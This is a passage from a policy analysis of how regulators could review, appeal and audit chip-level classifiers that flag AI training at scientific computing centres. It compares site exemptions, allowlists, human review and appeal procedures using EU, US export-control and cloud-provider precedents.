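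A fixed hardware limit would leave no individual decision to review. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, suggest that policymakers could specify gaming chips whose architecture is "inherently limited in AI performance". A laboratory that ran simulations on a similarly limited chip would never receive a flag, wait for an expert or disclose its code. However, the limit would apply even to small, harmless training runs, and any program that needed the limited resource would always run slowly on that chip. Buyers could test for this before paying, which is an advantage over a restriction imposed halfway through a project. Fixed limits would suit a weather service that runs a few stable programs, but not a university whose researchers want to combine simulation with AI.

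### Who should review a flag

A **computing centre's own staff** usually know the most about a flagged job. They have read the application for computing time, can telephone the project leader and may already have access to the files. But the centre wants to keep its machine busy and its users content, and it may have to explain to its funders why it hosted a prohibited run. These interests make its staff a poor choice for the final decision on a large job, though they are well suited to handling the question to the site.

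Cloud providers have similar visibility into their customers' work. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could verify what AI developers do and enforce rules against them. A provider that found a violation would take predefined actions, such as reporting it to a regulator or restricting the customer's access to computing. Heim and colleagues compare this with the checks that banks make on their customers. In many cases, the provider would disclose its records only under existing legal powers, although regulators might require it to report very large training runs.

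Heim and colleagues offer this as a conceptual model aimed at the few large companies that can build frontier models. They note that privacy law generally restricts data about companies less than data about individuals. University job records often belong to a named student, so a provider that applies the model to science will often face tighter privacy restrictions.

A provider earns money from the customer whose job it reviews, which gives it a reason to dismiss flags. Heavy fines for failing to catch prohibited training would push it toward excessive caution. Banks under comparable pressure have sometimes closed the accounts of whole groups of customers to avoid checking them individually, and a provider might decide that a small university isn't worth the risk. The conflict of interest is worst when the provider is also an AI developer. Heim and colleagues would extend their rules to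 companies that use their own computing internally, but such a company should not judge whether its own training run breaks those rules.

The **chip maker** knows the hardware best, so it could help experts interpret unusual readings, but it would usually have to ask someone else who was running the job. It also has a commercial interest in what its chips can do. Nvidia was launching a separate line of processors for miners while it was limiting mining on gaming cards. A maker that decided which scientific programs ran at full speed could likewise steer laboratories towards a more expensive product.

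A **regulator** has the legal authority to restrict a job and loses no revenue by doing so. It can also see patterns that no single provider can. Reuel and colleagues warn that customers may divide their work among several accounts, providers or clusters to avoid classification, and only someone with records from all of them could connect the parts. However, a regulator may have few staff who can read a scientific program, and every file it receives is one more copy outside the laboratory. Its officials will also get far more blame for a dangerous model they missed than for a simulation they slowed.

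These strengths and weaknesses suggest dividing the work. Local staff would question the project leader first, because they can settle most cases in a few minutes. In the remaining cases, two specialists from other institutions would sign a confidentiality agreement, examine the job at the centre and take no files away. They would send the regulator a short report giving their conclusion and reasons, but no code. The regulator would decide on any restriction and be responsible for it if the group appealed. If the two specialists disagreed, the job should keep running unless the act-or-wait rule justified throttling it.

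### Reviewers who decide by habit

Human review protects scientists only if reviewers examine the flags, and evidence from other fields is discouraging. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and in a 2006 review van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Overriding them was often correct because many were unimportant, but a doctor who dismisses nearly all warnings can also dismiss an important one.

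Rare targets are also easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for tools, much as airport screeners look for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer with an hour and a telephone has advantages over someone glancing at a picture. Still, at a scientific centre where 3% of flags are correct, a reviewer may see dozens of harmless simulations between training runs, and it becomes natural to assume that the next flag is another climate model.

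A reviewer may also fall into the opposite habit of approving every restriction the classifier suggests, because they trust it or fear the consequences of a mistake. The classifier's output would then determine the decisions, even though the procedure would still look like human review.

The most reliable remedy is to send reviewers fewer flags. In the base case, ignoring single-node jobs reduces the monthly total, correct flags included, from about 800 to about 280. The regulator can also plant test cases, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto luggage scans. These should include training runs under a false name, to catch reviewers who dismiss every flag, and ordinary simulations with suspicious readings, to catch those who restrict every job.

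The reviewers could also write down what they think the job is before they see the classifier's probability. A reviewer who sees "97% training" first may only look for signs that the classifier is right, whereas one who has already written "molecular dynamics, no model" needs a reason to change that answer. This takes a few minutes per flag and leaves a record of whether the reviewers ever disagree with the classifier.

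## Appealing a decision and restoring access

Even with careful review, regulators will sometimes slow or stop a legitimate computing job. The research group then needs a new reviewer to look at the decision and a way to recover what it lost. There appears to be no appeal procedure for throttled AI chips. The closest equivalents are in the EU AI Act, US export controls and the rules of a cloud company that suspends customers it suspects of mining cryptocurrency.

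An appeal helps a working scientist only if the answer comes in time. Suppose the university group's climate results are due in 14 days, the run needs eight more days at full speed, and a regulator restricts the job today. If the chips run at a fraction *s* of full speed until the appeal succeeds after *D* days, the group meets its deadline only if

*sD* + (14 − *D*) ≥ 8, or *D* ≤ 6 ÷ (1 − *s*).

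If the regulator has stopped the job (*s* = 0), the appeal must succeed within six days. At half speed, the group can wait 12 days. These figures exclude restart and queue time.

### Contesting a classification under the EU AI Act

*Article 51* of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

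The Swiss language model Apertus took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Suppose that its developers plan a successor with twice as much training, and that the Act's research exclusions do not cover it. In the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the procedure has these parts:

1. **Notification.** The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it.
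2. **Arguments.** With the notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean that it does not present systemic risks.
3. **Decision.** If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the class.
4. **Designation.** The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
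5. **Reassessment.** The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to look again after six months, and six months after each refusal.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that, under the Commission's guidelines, notification may be due before training is complete. The Swiss developers would know from their own plan that the run would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the arguments must show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, so a scientific purpose would not be enough. Test results would be the best evidence, but before training ends the developers would have no finished model to test and would have to predict its abilities from smaller models.

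A request for reassessment must contain new reasons that have arisen since the designation, so it cannot replace an appeal. If the Commission misread the original evidence, the provider would have to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Many scientific models would never reach this procedure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations specifically to predict weather. If it can do only a narrow set of tasks, the Commission does not consider it general-purpose, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A chip-level appeal should likewise let a group argue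 that its job is not training, or that the rule does not cover that kind of training, before anyone assesses how dangerous the model is.

There appears to be no public record of a provider contesting a classification or requesting reassessment, so it is unknown how long the Commission takes to answer a provider's arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the 60-member scientific panel has held its first meeting.

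The missing deadline does little harm under the Act, because classification does not stop the training run, but it would do a lot of harm under a chip-level rule that slowed the run until officials replied.

The burden of proof should also differ from Article 52 and fall on the regulator. Article 52 places it on the provider, which is reasonable because the presumption rests on an amount of computing that the provider can calculate. A flag, by contrast, is inferred from sensor readings, and in the base case three out of four flags are wrong.

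### Three US routes

US export control rules give different rights to a supplier when officials intend to refuse its licence application, to someone harmed by another official decision, and to an organisation on the Entity List.

Applicants can respond to **an intended denial** before it becomes final. Under its *Part 750*, as of March 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must notify the applicant within five days of deciding to deny a licence. The notice gives the legal basis, the specific considerations as far as national security permits, and any changes to the application that would lead BIS to reconsider. It also names an official who can discuss the case. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS says by the 45th day that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final without further notice.

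The list of possible changes is worth copying. For example, a regulator could tell the climate group that it would restore full speed if the group halved its chip count, or if counters showed that its arithmetic was mostly 64-bit. The rule on silence is a poor model because the official's decision stands even if the official never reads the reply. Under another rule in the same regulations, an agency that fails to give a reasoned recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection to BIS's decision. A chip-level appeal should also treat officials' silence as no objection.

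Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may appeal to the Under Secretary, who heads BIS, according to the bureau's *Part 756* as of August 2026. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice and include a full written statement. The appellant can ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. The decision must be in writing, give reasons, and come within a "reasonable time".

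The original decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay, which temporarily suspends it. The Under Secretary can delegate the appeal to another BIS official, but BIS is still reviewing its own decision.

Four kinds of decision fall outside part 756:

- issuing, amending or revoking a regulation;
- most penalties and other enforcement orders;
- decisions on requests to leave or change an entry on the Entity List, the Unverified List or the list of military end users;
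- decisions on whether one licence exception is available for certain military equipment.

**Removal from the Entity List** therefore has its own procedure. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds organisations by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. It votes within 30 days after its chair circulates a request, unless all its members agree to postpone. An agency that disagrees with the result can take the matter to more senior officials and eventually to the President, but the organisation that asked for removal cannot (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an August 2026 copy of the rules). The reply to the organisation must give the decision and say that it is final, but need not give reasons.

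Requests sometimes succeed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has published a rule removing a party because the committee approved its request. But each request takes about 15 hours to prepare, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026). Different voting rules for adding and removing names may suit a list of suspected smugglers, where officials worry more about removing a guilty party than about keeping an innocent one listed. But when a classifier has misjudged a research centre, those rules would let a single sceptical agency hold up the correction.

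A suspended amendment would let a foreign company at least half owned by listed entities ask to be excluded from its owner's entry. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS has delayed the wider rule, which would extend listed entities' restrictions to these affiliates. A university that rents chips could need a similar right, since a restriction on its cloud provider would slow the university's computing job.

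### Cloud projects suspended for mining

Google Cloud's procedure is the closest to a chip-level appeal, because it covers customers whose computing an algorithm has misjudged. According to Google's *Policy violations FAQ*, the company's algorithms consider a project's resources, its past usage and how malicious projects behave. Google normally warns the owner before suspending a project, but it can suspend one without notice in a security emergency. A later version of the FAQ adds that customers need Google's written approval before mining cryptocurrency, which works much like an allowlist.

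Suspending a project shuts down whatever it is running. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google marks a project for deletion after it has been suspended for nine months and fully deletes it about 30 days later. A research group could therefore lose its data as well as the interrupted run.

The owner of the Google Cloud project submits the appeal. Google Cloud asks what caused the problem, how the customer fixed it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had compromised the project. These questions make sense when a hacker has used the account for cryptocurrency mining, but a scientist whose simulation only looked like mining has no cause or fix to report. In its FAQ, Google Cloud tells such customers to submit a business justification and describes their cases as "extremely rare", without giving a figure.

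Google's stated reply time is two business days, but appeals can take longer. ErikaB (2026), a community manager, writes in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* that they sometimes take up to three weeks, and that sending a second appeal can put a customer back in the queue.

Complaints on user forums show that suspended customers may lack the information needed to investigate a flag or avoid another one. The complaints don't show how often this happens, and nobody has checked them independently. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the developer of a web application says the suspension cut off access to the logs needed to investigate, and asks which resource and period triggered the flag. In *Project stopped due to "potential violation"*, another user, davedw, says the flagged program only collected product data from a website's interface, and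 asks how to avoid another flag.

If a chip-level rule copied each of these procedures, a climate job that needs an answer within six days would fare as follows:

| Procedure | Time allowed for the answer | Position meanwhile | Would the group meet its deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | None set | Training can continue | Yes, because nothing stops the job |
| Reply to an intended US denial | Up to 45 days after the notice | No licence | Only if BIS answers unusually early |
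| Part 756 appeal | A "reasonable time" | Decision stands without a stay | Probably only with a stay |
| Entity List removal | A vote within 30 days, unless postponed | Listing stands | Only if the vote comes unusually early |
| Google Cloud appeal | Two business days, but sometimes three weeks | Project stays suspended | Yes at the stated speed, no at three weeks |

### Terms for an appeal against throttling

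A workable appeal for scientific users could have these terms:

| Element | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Who may appeal | Any user, project leader, site or cloud customer whom the restriction directly harms |
| Notice | A written notice when the restriction begins, with reasons and the name of the responsible official |
| Evidence | Declarations, scheduler records, telemetry, expert inspection or a supervised rerun |
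| Decision-maker | A lawyer, a GPU engineer and a computational scientist from outside the regulator, none of whom took part earlier |
| Deadlines | 30 days to appeal, then one working day for an interim ruling and five for a final one |
| The job meanwhile | The panel restores full speed, with closer monitoring, unless the regulator shows strong evidence of covered training |

The right to appeal should be broad because the people involved have different incentives. A cloud provider may have little incentive to appeal for one small university, while a doctoral student may be unable to use a form reserved for the account's owner. A computing centre should be able to bring a single appeal on behalf of all users of a misclassified program. If several people appeal against the same restriction, the panel can merge the cases without anyone losing their place in the queue.

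The interim ruling matters more to the climate group than the final one. If the regulator stops the group's job on a Friday evening and the group appeals on Monday morning, an interim ruling would come by Tuesday, four days after the stop, which is soon enough. The final ruling would come the following Monday, after ten days, which is too late. If the panel misses either deadline, the job should return to full speed until the panel rules.

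Seven days of throttling, as in the escalation steps suggested earlier, would do less damage. The group would run at half speed for a week and full speed after that, finishing on day 12 even without an appeal. A 14-day suspension would use up all the time it has. In both cases the panel should finish the appeal even after the restriction ends, because the finding against the group stays on its record.

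The regulator may object that a dishonest developer would appeal simply to gain time. As with the earlier review, a few extra days matter little under a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under the treaty draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, however, 1,000 chips could complete about a fifth of a prohibited run during the wait for a final ruling. Suspicious jobs would then probably have to stay throttled during the appeal, with honest groups compensated afterwards.

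### Giving reasons without revealing the classifier

To contest a flag, a group needs an explanation of why its job looked like training, but that explanation can also help a developer disguise its next training run. For example, if a notice mentions regular dips in power after each update to the model, the developer can add other work to fill the dips. A developer could also submit trial jobs and appeal each flag to collect explanations.

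However, secrecy has limited value here. Researchers have already published the readings and statistics their classifiers use, and a developer with enough chips can build a similar classifier and test disguises on it. The details worth protecting are mainly the exact threshold, the weight the classifier gives each reading, and any sensors developers do not know about.

A useful notice can leave all of these out. It should identify the job, the chips and the hours in question, the rule the regulator applied, and the general kind of evidence, such as power or network traffic. The group should also keep read-only access to its files and logs. With that information, the climate group could check what its program was doing at the time and perhaps find an innocent cause, such as a Fourier transform.

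US export rules allow more secrecy. If BIS relied on classified information, it can submit that information to a court without showing it to the other side. A judge then checks the evidence, but nobody who understands the appellant's work can point out a technical mistake in it.

**A cleared expert** could examine the classifier's details and argue for the group. British courts have used a similar arrangement since the late 1990s in cases involving secret intelligence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the person affected, but usually cannot discuss the evidence with them. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights held in a detention case that the person must still learn enough to give the advocate useful instructions. In a chip-level appeal, the expert should question the group about its program before seeing the classifier's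 details, while they can still talk freely. There may be few people with both the clearance and the technical knowledge, and the regulator should not choose among them.

**A supervised rerun** can settle some appeals without revealing how the classifier works. The group restarts its program from a state saved just before the flagged period, while an inspector confirms what is running. If the classifier flags the simulation again, the classifier is clearly mistaken. If it does not, the original flag may have been a random error, or the chips may have been running something else. The inspector also compares the rerun's result with the next saved state from the original run, which helps to distinguish these two possibilities.

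The rerun needs the same input and, ideally, the same number of chips, because both can change the readings. Few regulators would keep a spare 1,000-chip machine. A one-hour rerun on the group's original machine would take about 0.2% as long as a three-week run, but if the operator might falsify the readings, an inspector would have to attach independent sensors. A small test machine is cheaper and better suited to jobs on one or two nodes.

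### What a successful appeal should restore

Winning an appeal can mean several different things, and a group may need more than one of them.

**Restoring speed** takes effect soonest. Once the regulator withdraws its order, the job continues or restarts from its last saved state. A stopped job should return to the front of the queue, and a throttled job needs a longer time limit.

**Replacement node-hours** make up for wasted computing. The climate job uses 125 nodes, so six days at half speed would use 18,000 node-hours of the group's allocation but do only 9,000 node-hours of work, and the group should get the other 9,000 back. If the job had instead stopped completely half an hour after its last save, it would have wasted only about 60 node-hours, plus the restart, but a stop threatens the deadline much more. A refund based on node-hours alone would therefore undervalue delay. If a busy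 centre supplies the replacement time from its own machine, other scientists wait longer because of the regulator's mistake. A regulator that had to buy the time would have a reason to reduce wrong flags. A group that rents its chips should get money back instead of node-hours.

A missed deadline is harder to repair. The regulator could write promptly to the funder or conference to confirm that the group was not at fault, but it could not force either to accept late results.

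Reviewers may judge a new flag partly by a group's history, so the regulator should mark an overturned flag as wrong and tell everyone who received it, including the cloud provider. It should not delete the entry, because the flag is useful evidence about the classifier.

**A new allowlist entry** keeps the next run from being blocked. It should cover only the program and conditions that the panel examined, with limits on chip count and duration. Approval of one climate run on 1,000 chips is weak grounds for allowing a version that trains a neural network on 10,000.

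**Correcting the classifier** could protect people who never appealed. Its developers can add the misclassified job to the training data as an example of legitimate work, or add a measurement that distinguishes it from model training. They then have to check that the change has not made real model training easier to hide. This may take months, which is too slow for someone with a two-week deadline, but without it the same error can recur. In *Project repeatedly suspended*, a 2019 discussion among Google Cloud users, one customer describes being assured that the suspensions would not happen again, but still does not know why the project appeared to be mining cryptocurrency.

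### Why successful appeals undercount wrong flags

A regulator may be tempted to treat the number of successful appeals as the number of mistakes. The true number is usually much higher, because a wrong flag has to pass several stages before it becomes a successful appeal. Take the 606 wrong flags a month in the base case, and suppose, with invented figures for the later stages, that:

- staff and experts dismiss 570 of them, which leaves 36 restricted jobs;
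- 12 of the 36 groups appeal;
- nine of the 12 win.

The regulator would count nine errors, or 1.5% of the wrong flags, and would see only a quarter of the wrongly restricted jobs. If appeals became harder to file and only four groups tried to appeal, the official error count would fall even though the classifier had not improved.

Scientists have good reasons not to appeal. A single-node job typically ends before anyone could fill in the form, and a group with a deadline may prefer to move to another machine. If an appeal took 15 hours to prepare, as an Entity List request does, it would rarely be worthwhile for a small job. Others may lose valid appeals, for example because a company will not let them disclose the program. The number of successful appeals would therefore understate the number of mistaken restrictions, unless it were very common for real covered training to win on appeal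 because the regulator broke its own procedure or a developer deceived the panel.

The proportion of appeals that succeed is also misleading, because groups with strong evidence are more likely to appeal. A 75% success rate therefore does not mean that 75% of restrictions were wrong. A regulator can get a better estimate by having experts check a random sample of all flags, contested or not. If 75 out of 100 sampled flags were wrong, the share of all flags that were wrong would probably be between about 66% and 84%.

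## Auditing exemptions and comparing the four designs on one case

A random sample of flags can show how often the classifier is wrong, but it leaves out every job that an exemption protected. If a group used its exemption to train a covered model, the violation might go unnoticed unless auditors also checked exempt jobs. The better those audits work, the more protection a regulator can safely offer exempt groups.

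### How many jobs to audit

In a random job audit, an auditor picks an exempt job by lot and compares its declaration with the program, the scheduler's records and any telemetry. Suppose that a share *q* of exempt jobs break the conditions. Each audit then has a probability of 1 − *q* of picking an honest job, so *n* audits all miss the breaches with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, the auditor needs

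(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *q*).

If 1% of exempt jobs break the conditions, *n* must be at least 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 audits.

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the centre. An exact calculation gives 296 jobs for a month's 20,000 and 298 for a year's 240,000. Assuming each audit takes two hours, a full sample every month would occupy nearly four people, while one sample spread over a year would take about 50 hours a month. An annual sample is more realistic for most centres, but a breach could then go unnoticed for months.

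The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every breach they look at. If they recognise only 80% of them, they need 373 audits.

Auditing a sample of exempt jobs can't prove that all of them meet the conditions. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, tells inspectors of plant shipments that sampling can only show, at a stated confidence, that a pest's frequency is below some level. Likewise, 299 clean audits would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of exempt jobs break the conditions. A centre with 20,000 exempt jobs a month could still have almost 200 breaches a month.

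### Sampling by chip-hours to find large runs

Sampling by job is unlikely to catch the breach that matters most, a single very large training run. If one of 20,000 jobs is such a run, 299 random audits have a 1.5% chance of including it.

The auditor can instead pick a random chip and a random hour, and audit whichever job was using that chip at that time. Large jobs use more chip-hours, so the auditor is more likely to pick them. At a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the treaty draft's limit, takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use 9.6% of them. The same formula gives

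*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.096) ≈ 30 audits.

Splitting the run into hundreds of short jobs would not help a developer avoid these audits, because the total chip-hours would stay the same, but the auditor would have to recognise each job as part of a larger run. The method is much weaker against small runs. Finding a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level above which the treaty draft requires approval, would take about 3,100 audits.

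Financial auditors face the same choice. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office publishes with the federal inspectors general, covers both attribute sampling and monetary unit sampling. Attribute sampling typically tests individual items for errors, while monetary unit sampling picks individual dollars and so is more likely to select large transactions.

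In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine if each chip occasionally logged a fingerprint of the model in its memory. An inspector responsible for 100,000 chips would need about 3,000 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations within 30 days of its end, but only 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Finding runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations among ten million chips worldwide would take roughly 232 inspectors, if each examined 1,000 chips a year.

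These figures do not apply directly to scientific sites. Shavit concludes that some chips must be exempt from the logging for now, because training is hard to distinguish from work such as climate modelling. An auditor at an exempt site would have no fingerprints to examine and would have to rely on the centre's own records.

### Inventories, logs and expiry dates

Inventory checks show whether the exempt chips are still at the site. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker describes how nuclear inspectors combine self-reported inventories, serial numbers, short notice and random selection. Short notice gives an operator less time to hide a problem, for instance by borrowing chips to fill a gap. Random selection prevents operators from knowing which items they could remove without being caught.

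The sample size should depend on how many missing chips would be dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its samples around the number of defective items that would yield enough nuclear material to matter, according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. If a regulator worried only about the loss of 1,000 or more of a centre's 10,000 chips, checking 29 random serial numbers would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To have the same chance of detecting a loss of 100 chips, it would need to check almost 300. Shavit would also have inspectors look for physical tampering, since most attacks on a chip's security leave visible damage.

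Retained logs let an auditor compare records that different people made for different purposes. Baker cites a case in which Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents indicated that it was for acid filtration. To avoid detection, a computing centre that altered its scheduler records would have to make them match its electricity use, its users' progress reports and the telemetry.

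A site-wide power meter could provide a record that the operator does not control. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that identifies training by the regular rhythm of its steps. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing.

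However, the simulated site was supposed to be running AI inference. A climate model has its own regular rhythm, so the meter might raise many more false alarms at a scientific centre. For now, its readings are better used to check the other records than to justify a penalty.

Expiry dates ensure that audits take place. Even if a site's registration runs for two years, its exemption could lapse each year unless auditors have completed their sample. If the auditors are late through no fault of the site, the exemption should continue until they finish. An allowlist entry should end with the project, but its logs should be kept until after the next audit.

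### Penalties and withdrawal for misuse

With random audits of 299 of the 20,000 monthly jobs, a group that breaks the conditions once has a 1.5% chance of being audited for it. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to be 67 times the gain, which is far too harsh for a student who forgot to declare a small training job. Chip-hour sampling has a 95% chance of detecting a large run, so the penalty there needs to be only slightly larger than the gain. Small breaches should therefore lead to correction and closer checking, with heavy penalties reserved for large or deliberate ones.

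US export enforcement has a similar pattern. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, the bureau sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. These cases range from aircraft parts to firearms, so they are weak evidence of how often computing centres would break rules.

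For exempt computing, the steps might be:

| What the auditor finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A late inventory or an incomplete log | A written warning and 30 days to correct it |
| An undeclared job that was not covered training | A corrected declaration, and more frequent audits of that project for six months |
| A repeated breach, or refusal of an audit | Suspension of the project's exemption |
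| Covered training under a false declaration | Immediate withdrawal of the project's exemption, an investigation of the site, and a fine or prosecution |

The regulator should withdraw the whole site's exemption only if the centre's management took part, ignored clear warnings or cannot account for a dangerous number of chips. A project that loses its exemption also needs a way to regain it. It could run under the ordinary rules until auditors have checked 59 of its jobs without finding a breach, which would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its jobs break the conditions.

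A regulator may also end an exemption because its policy has changed. In September 2025, BIS revoked Validated End User authorisations in China. Its annual report describes this as closing a loophole that let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there receive equipment without a licence, and contains no accusation that the factories misused it. A computing centre that loses its exemption because of a policy change should get a long notice period, and the public record should state that it did nothing wrong.

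### What export checks reveal about auditing

Nobody has published results from audits of exempt AI chips, but the US government does publish results from its end-use checks on foreign buyers. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), officials made 676 checks relating mainly to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years:

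- 544 (80%) had a favourable result;
- 38 (6%) found signs that the buyer had broken the rules;
- 94 (14%) remained unverified, for example because officials could not get into a building or find the company.

These percentages do not measure how common violations are, because BIS staff picked shipments that looked risky. BIS argued that its checks were effective because roughly 20% of them ended without a favourable result. That figure suggests that staff chose sensible targets, but it can't show how many violations there were among the shipments they didn't check. A regulator of exempt chips should therefore check a random sample as well as its chosen targets, and publish the two sets of results separately.

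The programme's follow-up was weak. Of the 38 checks that found signs of a violation, seven produced no recorded investigative lead. BIS never added 15 of the 94 unverified parties to its internal watch list, and it added another 19 only after the inspector general asked about them. Of the 157 files the inspector general examined, most of them chosen because the check had gone badly, 111 lacked supporting records in the main database. Staff later supplied documents for 79 of the 111 but could find none for seven.

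The inspector general also recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets annual targets for its checks. BIS's concern about rushed work is reasonable, but a number derived from a stated violation rate and confidence level would not be arbitrary. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, but its annual report does not give their results.

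The State Department runs similar checks on military exports through its Blue Lantern programme. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* (2026) reports that 27% of the more than 350 cases closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable. The most common cause, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. A company may refuse because it is hiding a violation or because it is protecting its secrets, so auditors of exempt chips should record refusals separately from proven misuse.

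### The four designs applied to the base case

In the base case, the classifier produces 198 right flags and 606 wrong ones a month from 20,000 jobs, using the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari published. The comparison below adds these assumptions, none of which anyone has measured:

- A full site exemption removes every flag.
- An allowlist clears 80% of the wrong flags and none of the right ones.
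- Reviewing a flag takes half an hour, the job runs at full speed meanwhile, and reviewers make the wrong decision 5% of the time.
- Without review, the system stops every job whose flag remains.
- Every group whose job is wrongly stopped appeals and wins after losing three days, and no covered run wins an appeal.

**A full site exemption** removes all 606 wrong flags and all 198 right ones. In the base case, 1% of jobs are covered training, so 299 random audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one covered run. On average, they would find three of the 200 covered runs. This might justify withdrawing the exemption, but by then most of the runs would have finished.

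**An allowlist alone** leaves 606 × 0.2 ≈ 121 wrong flags. Together with the 198 right flags, this raises precision from 25% to 62%.

**Human review alone** takes 402 hours a month (804 jobs at half an hour each), or about two and a half full-time staff. At a 5% error rate, reviewers wrongly restrict about 30 of the 606 jobs that aren't covered and wrongly dismiss about 10 of the 198 covered runs.

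**Appeals alone** let the system stop all 606 honest jobs first. At three days each, the groups lose 1,818 job-days.

**An allowlist followed by review** leaves 319 flags (121 + 198), which take about 160 hours to review. Reviewers wrongly restrict about 6 jobs and miss about 10 covered runs.

| Design | Honest jobs restricted | Flagged covered runs missed | Delay to honest jobs | Disclosure | Users left out |
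|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site exemption | 0 | 198 | None | Chip inventory and totals for each type of use | Cloud customers and others without a registered site |
| Allowlist | 121 | 0 | About 360 job-days | Program, size and length of every declared job | Groups whose programs are confidential or change constantly |
| Human review | 30 | 10 | About 90 job-days | Answers about 804 flagged jobs, with code for some | Groups that cannot answer in time |
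| Appeals | 606 | 0 | 1,818 job-days | Evidence for the panel in 606 cases | In practice, groups without the time or staff to appeal |
| Allowlist and review | 6 | 10 | About 18 job-days | Declarations, plus answers about 319 flagged jobs | Few, since undeclared jobs still get a review |

The 80% figure for the allowlist may be optimistic. At Indiana University, staff-installed software accounted for about a third of recorded GPU runs. If the allowlist covered only such software and cleared a third of the wrong flags, 404 wrong flags would remain. The allowlist and review together would then take about 300 hours and leave 20 wrong restrictions, which is still better than review alone.

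### When the ranking changes

Ranking the designs requires judging how bad it is to miss a covered run compared with wrongly restricting an honest job. If one missed run is as bad as five wrong restrictions, each design's score is its number of wrong restrictions plus five times its number of missed runs, and a lower score is better. The score leaves out staff time and treats all honest jobs alike, whatever their size.

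The table varies two of the assumptions, the share of covered runs that reviewers dismiss and the share that the allowlist wrongly admits:

| Assumptions | Allowlist and review | Review | Allowlist | Appeals | Site exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | **56** | 80 | 121 | 606 | 990 |
| Reviewers dismiss 30% of covered runs | 303 | 327 | **121** | 606 | 990 |
| The allowlist admits 10% of covered runs | 150 | **80** | 220 | 606 | 990 |
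| Both changes together | 372 | 327 | **220** | 606 | 990 |

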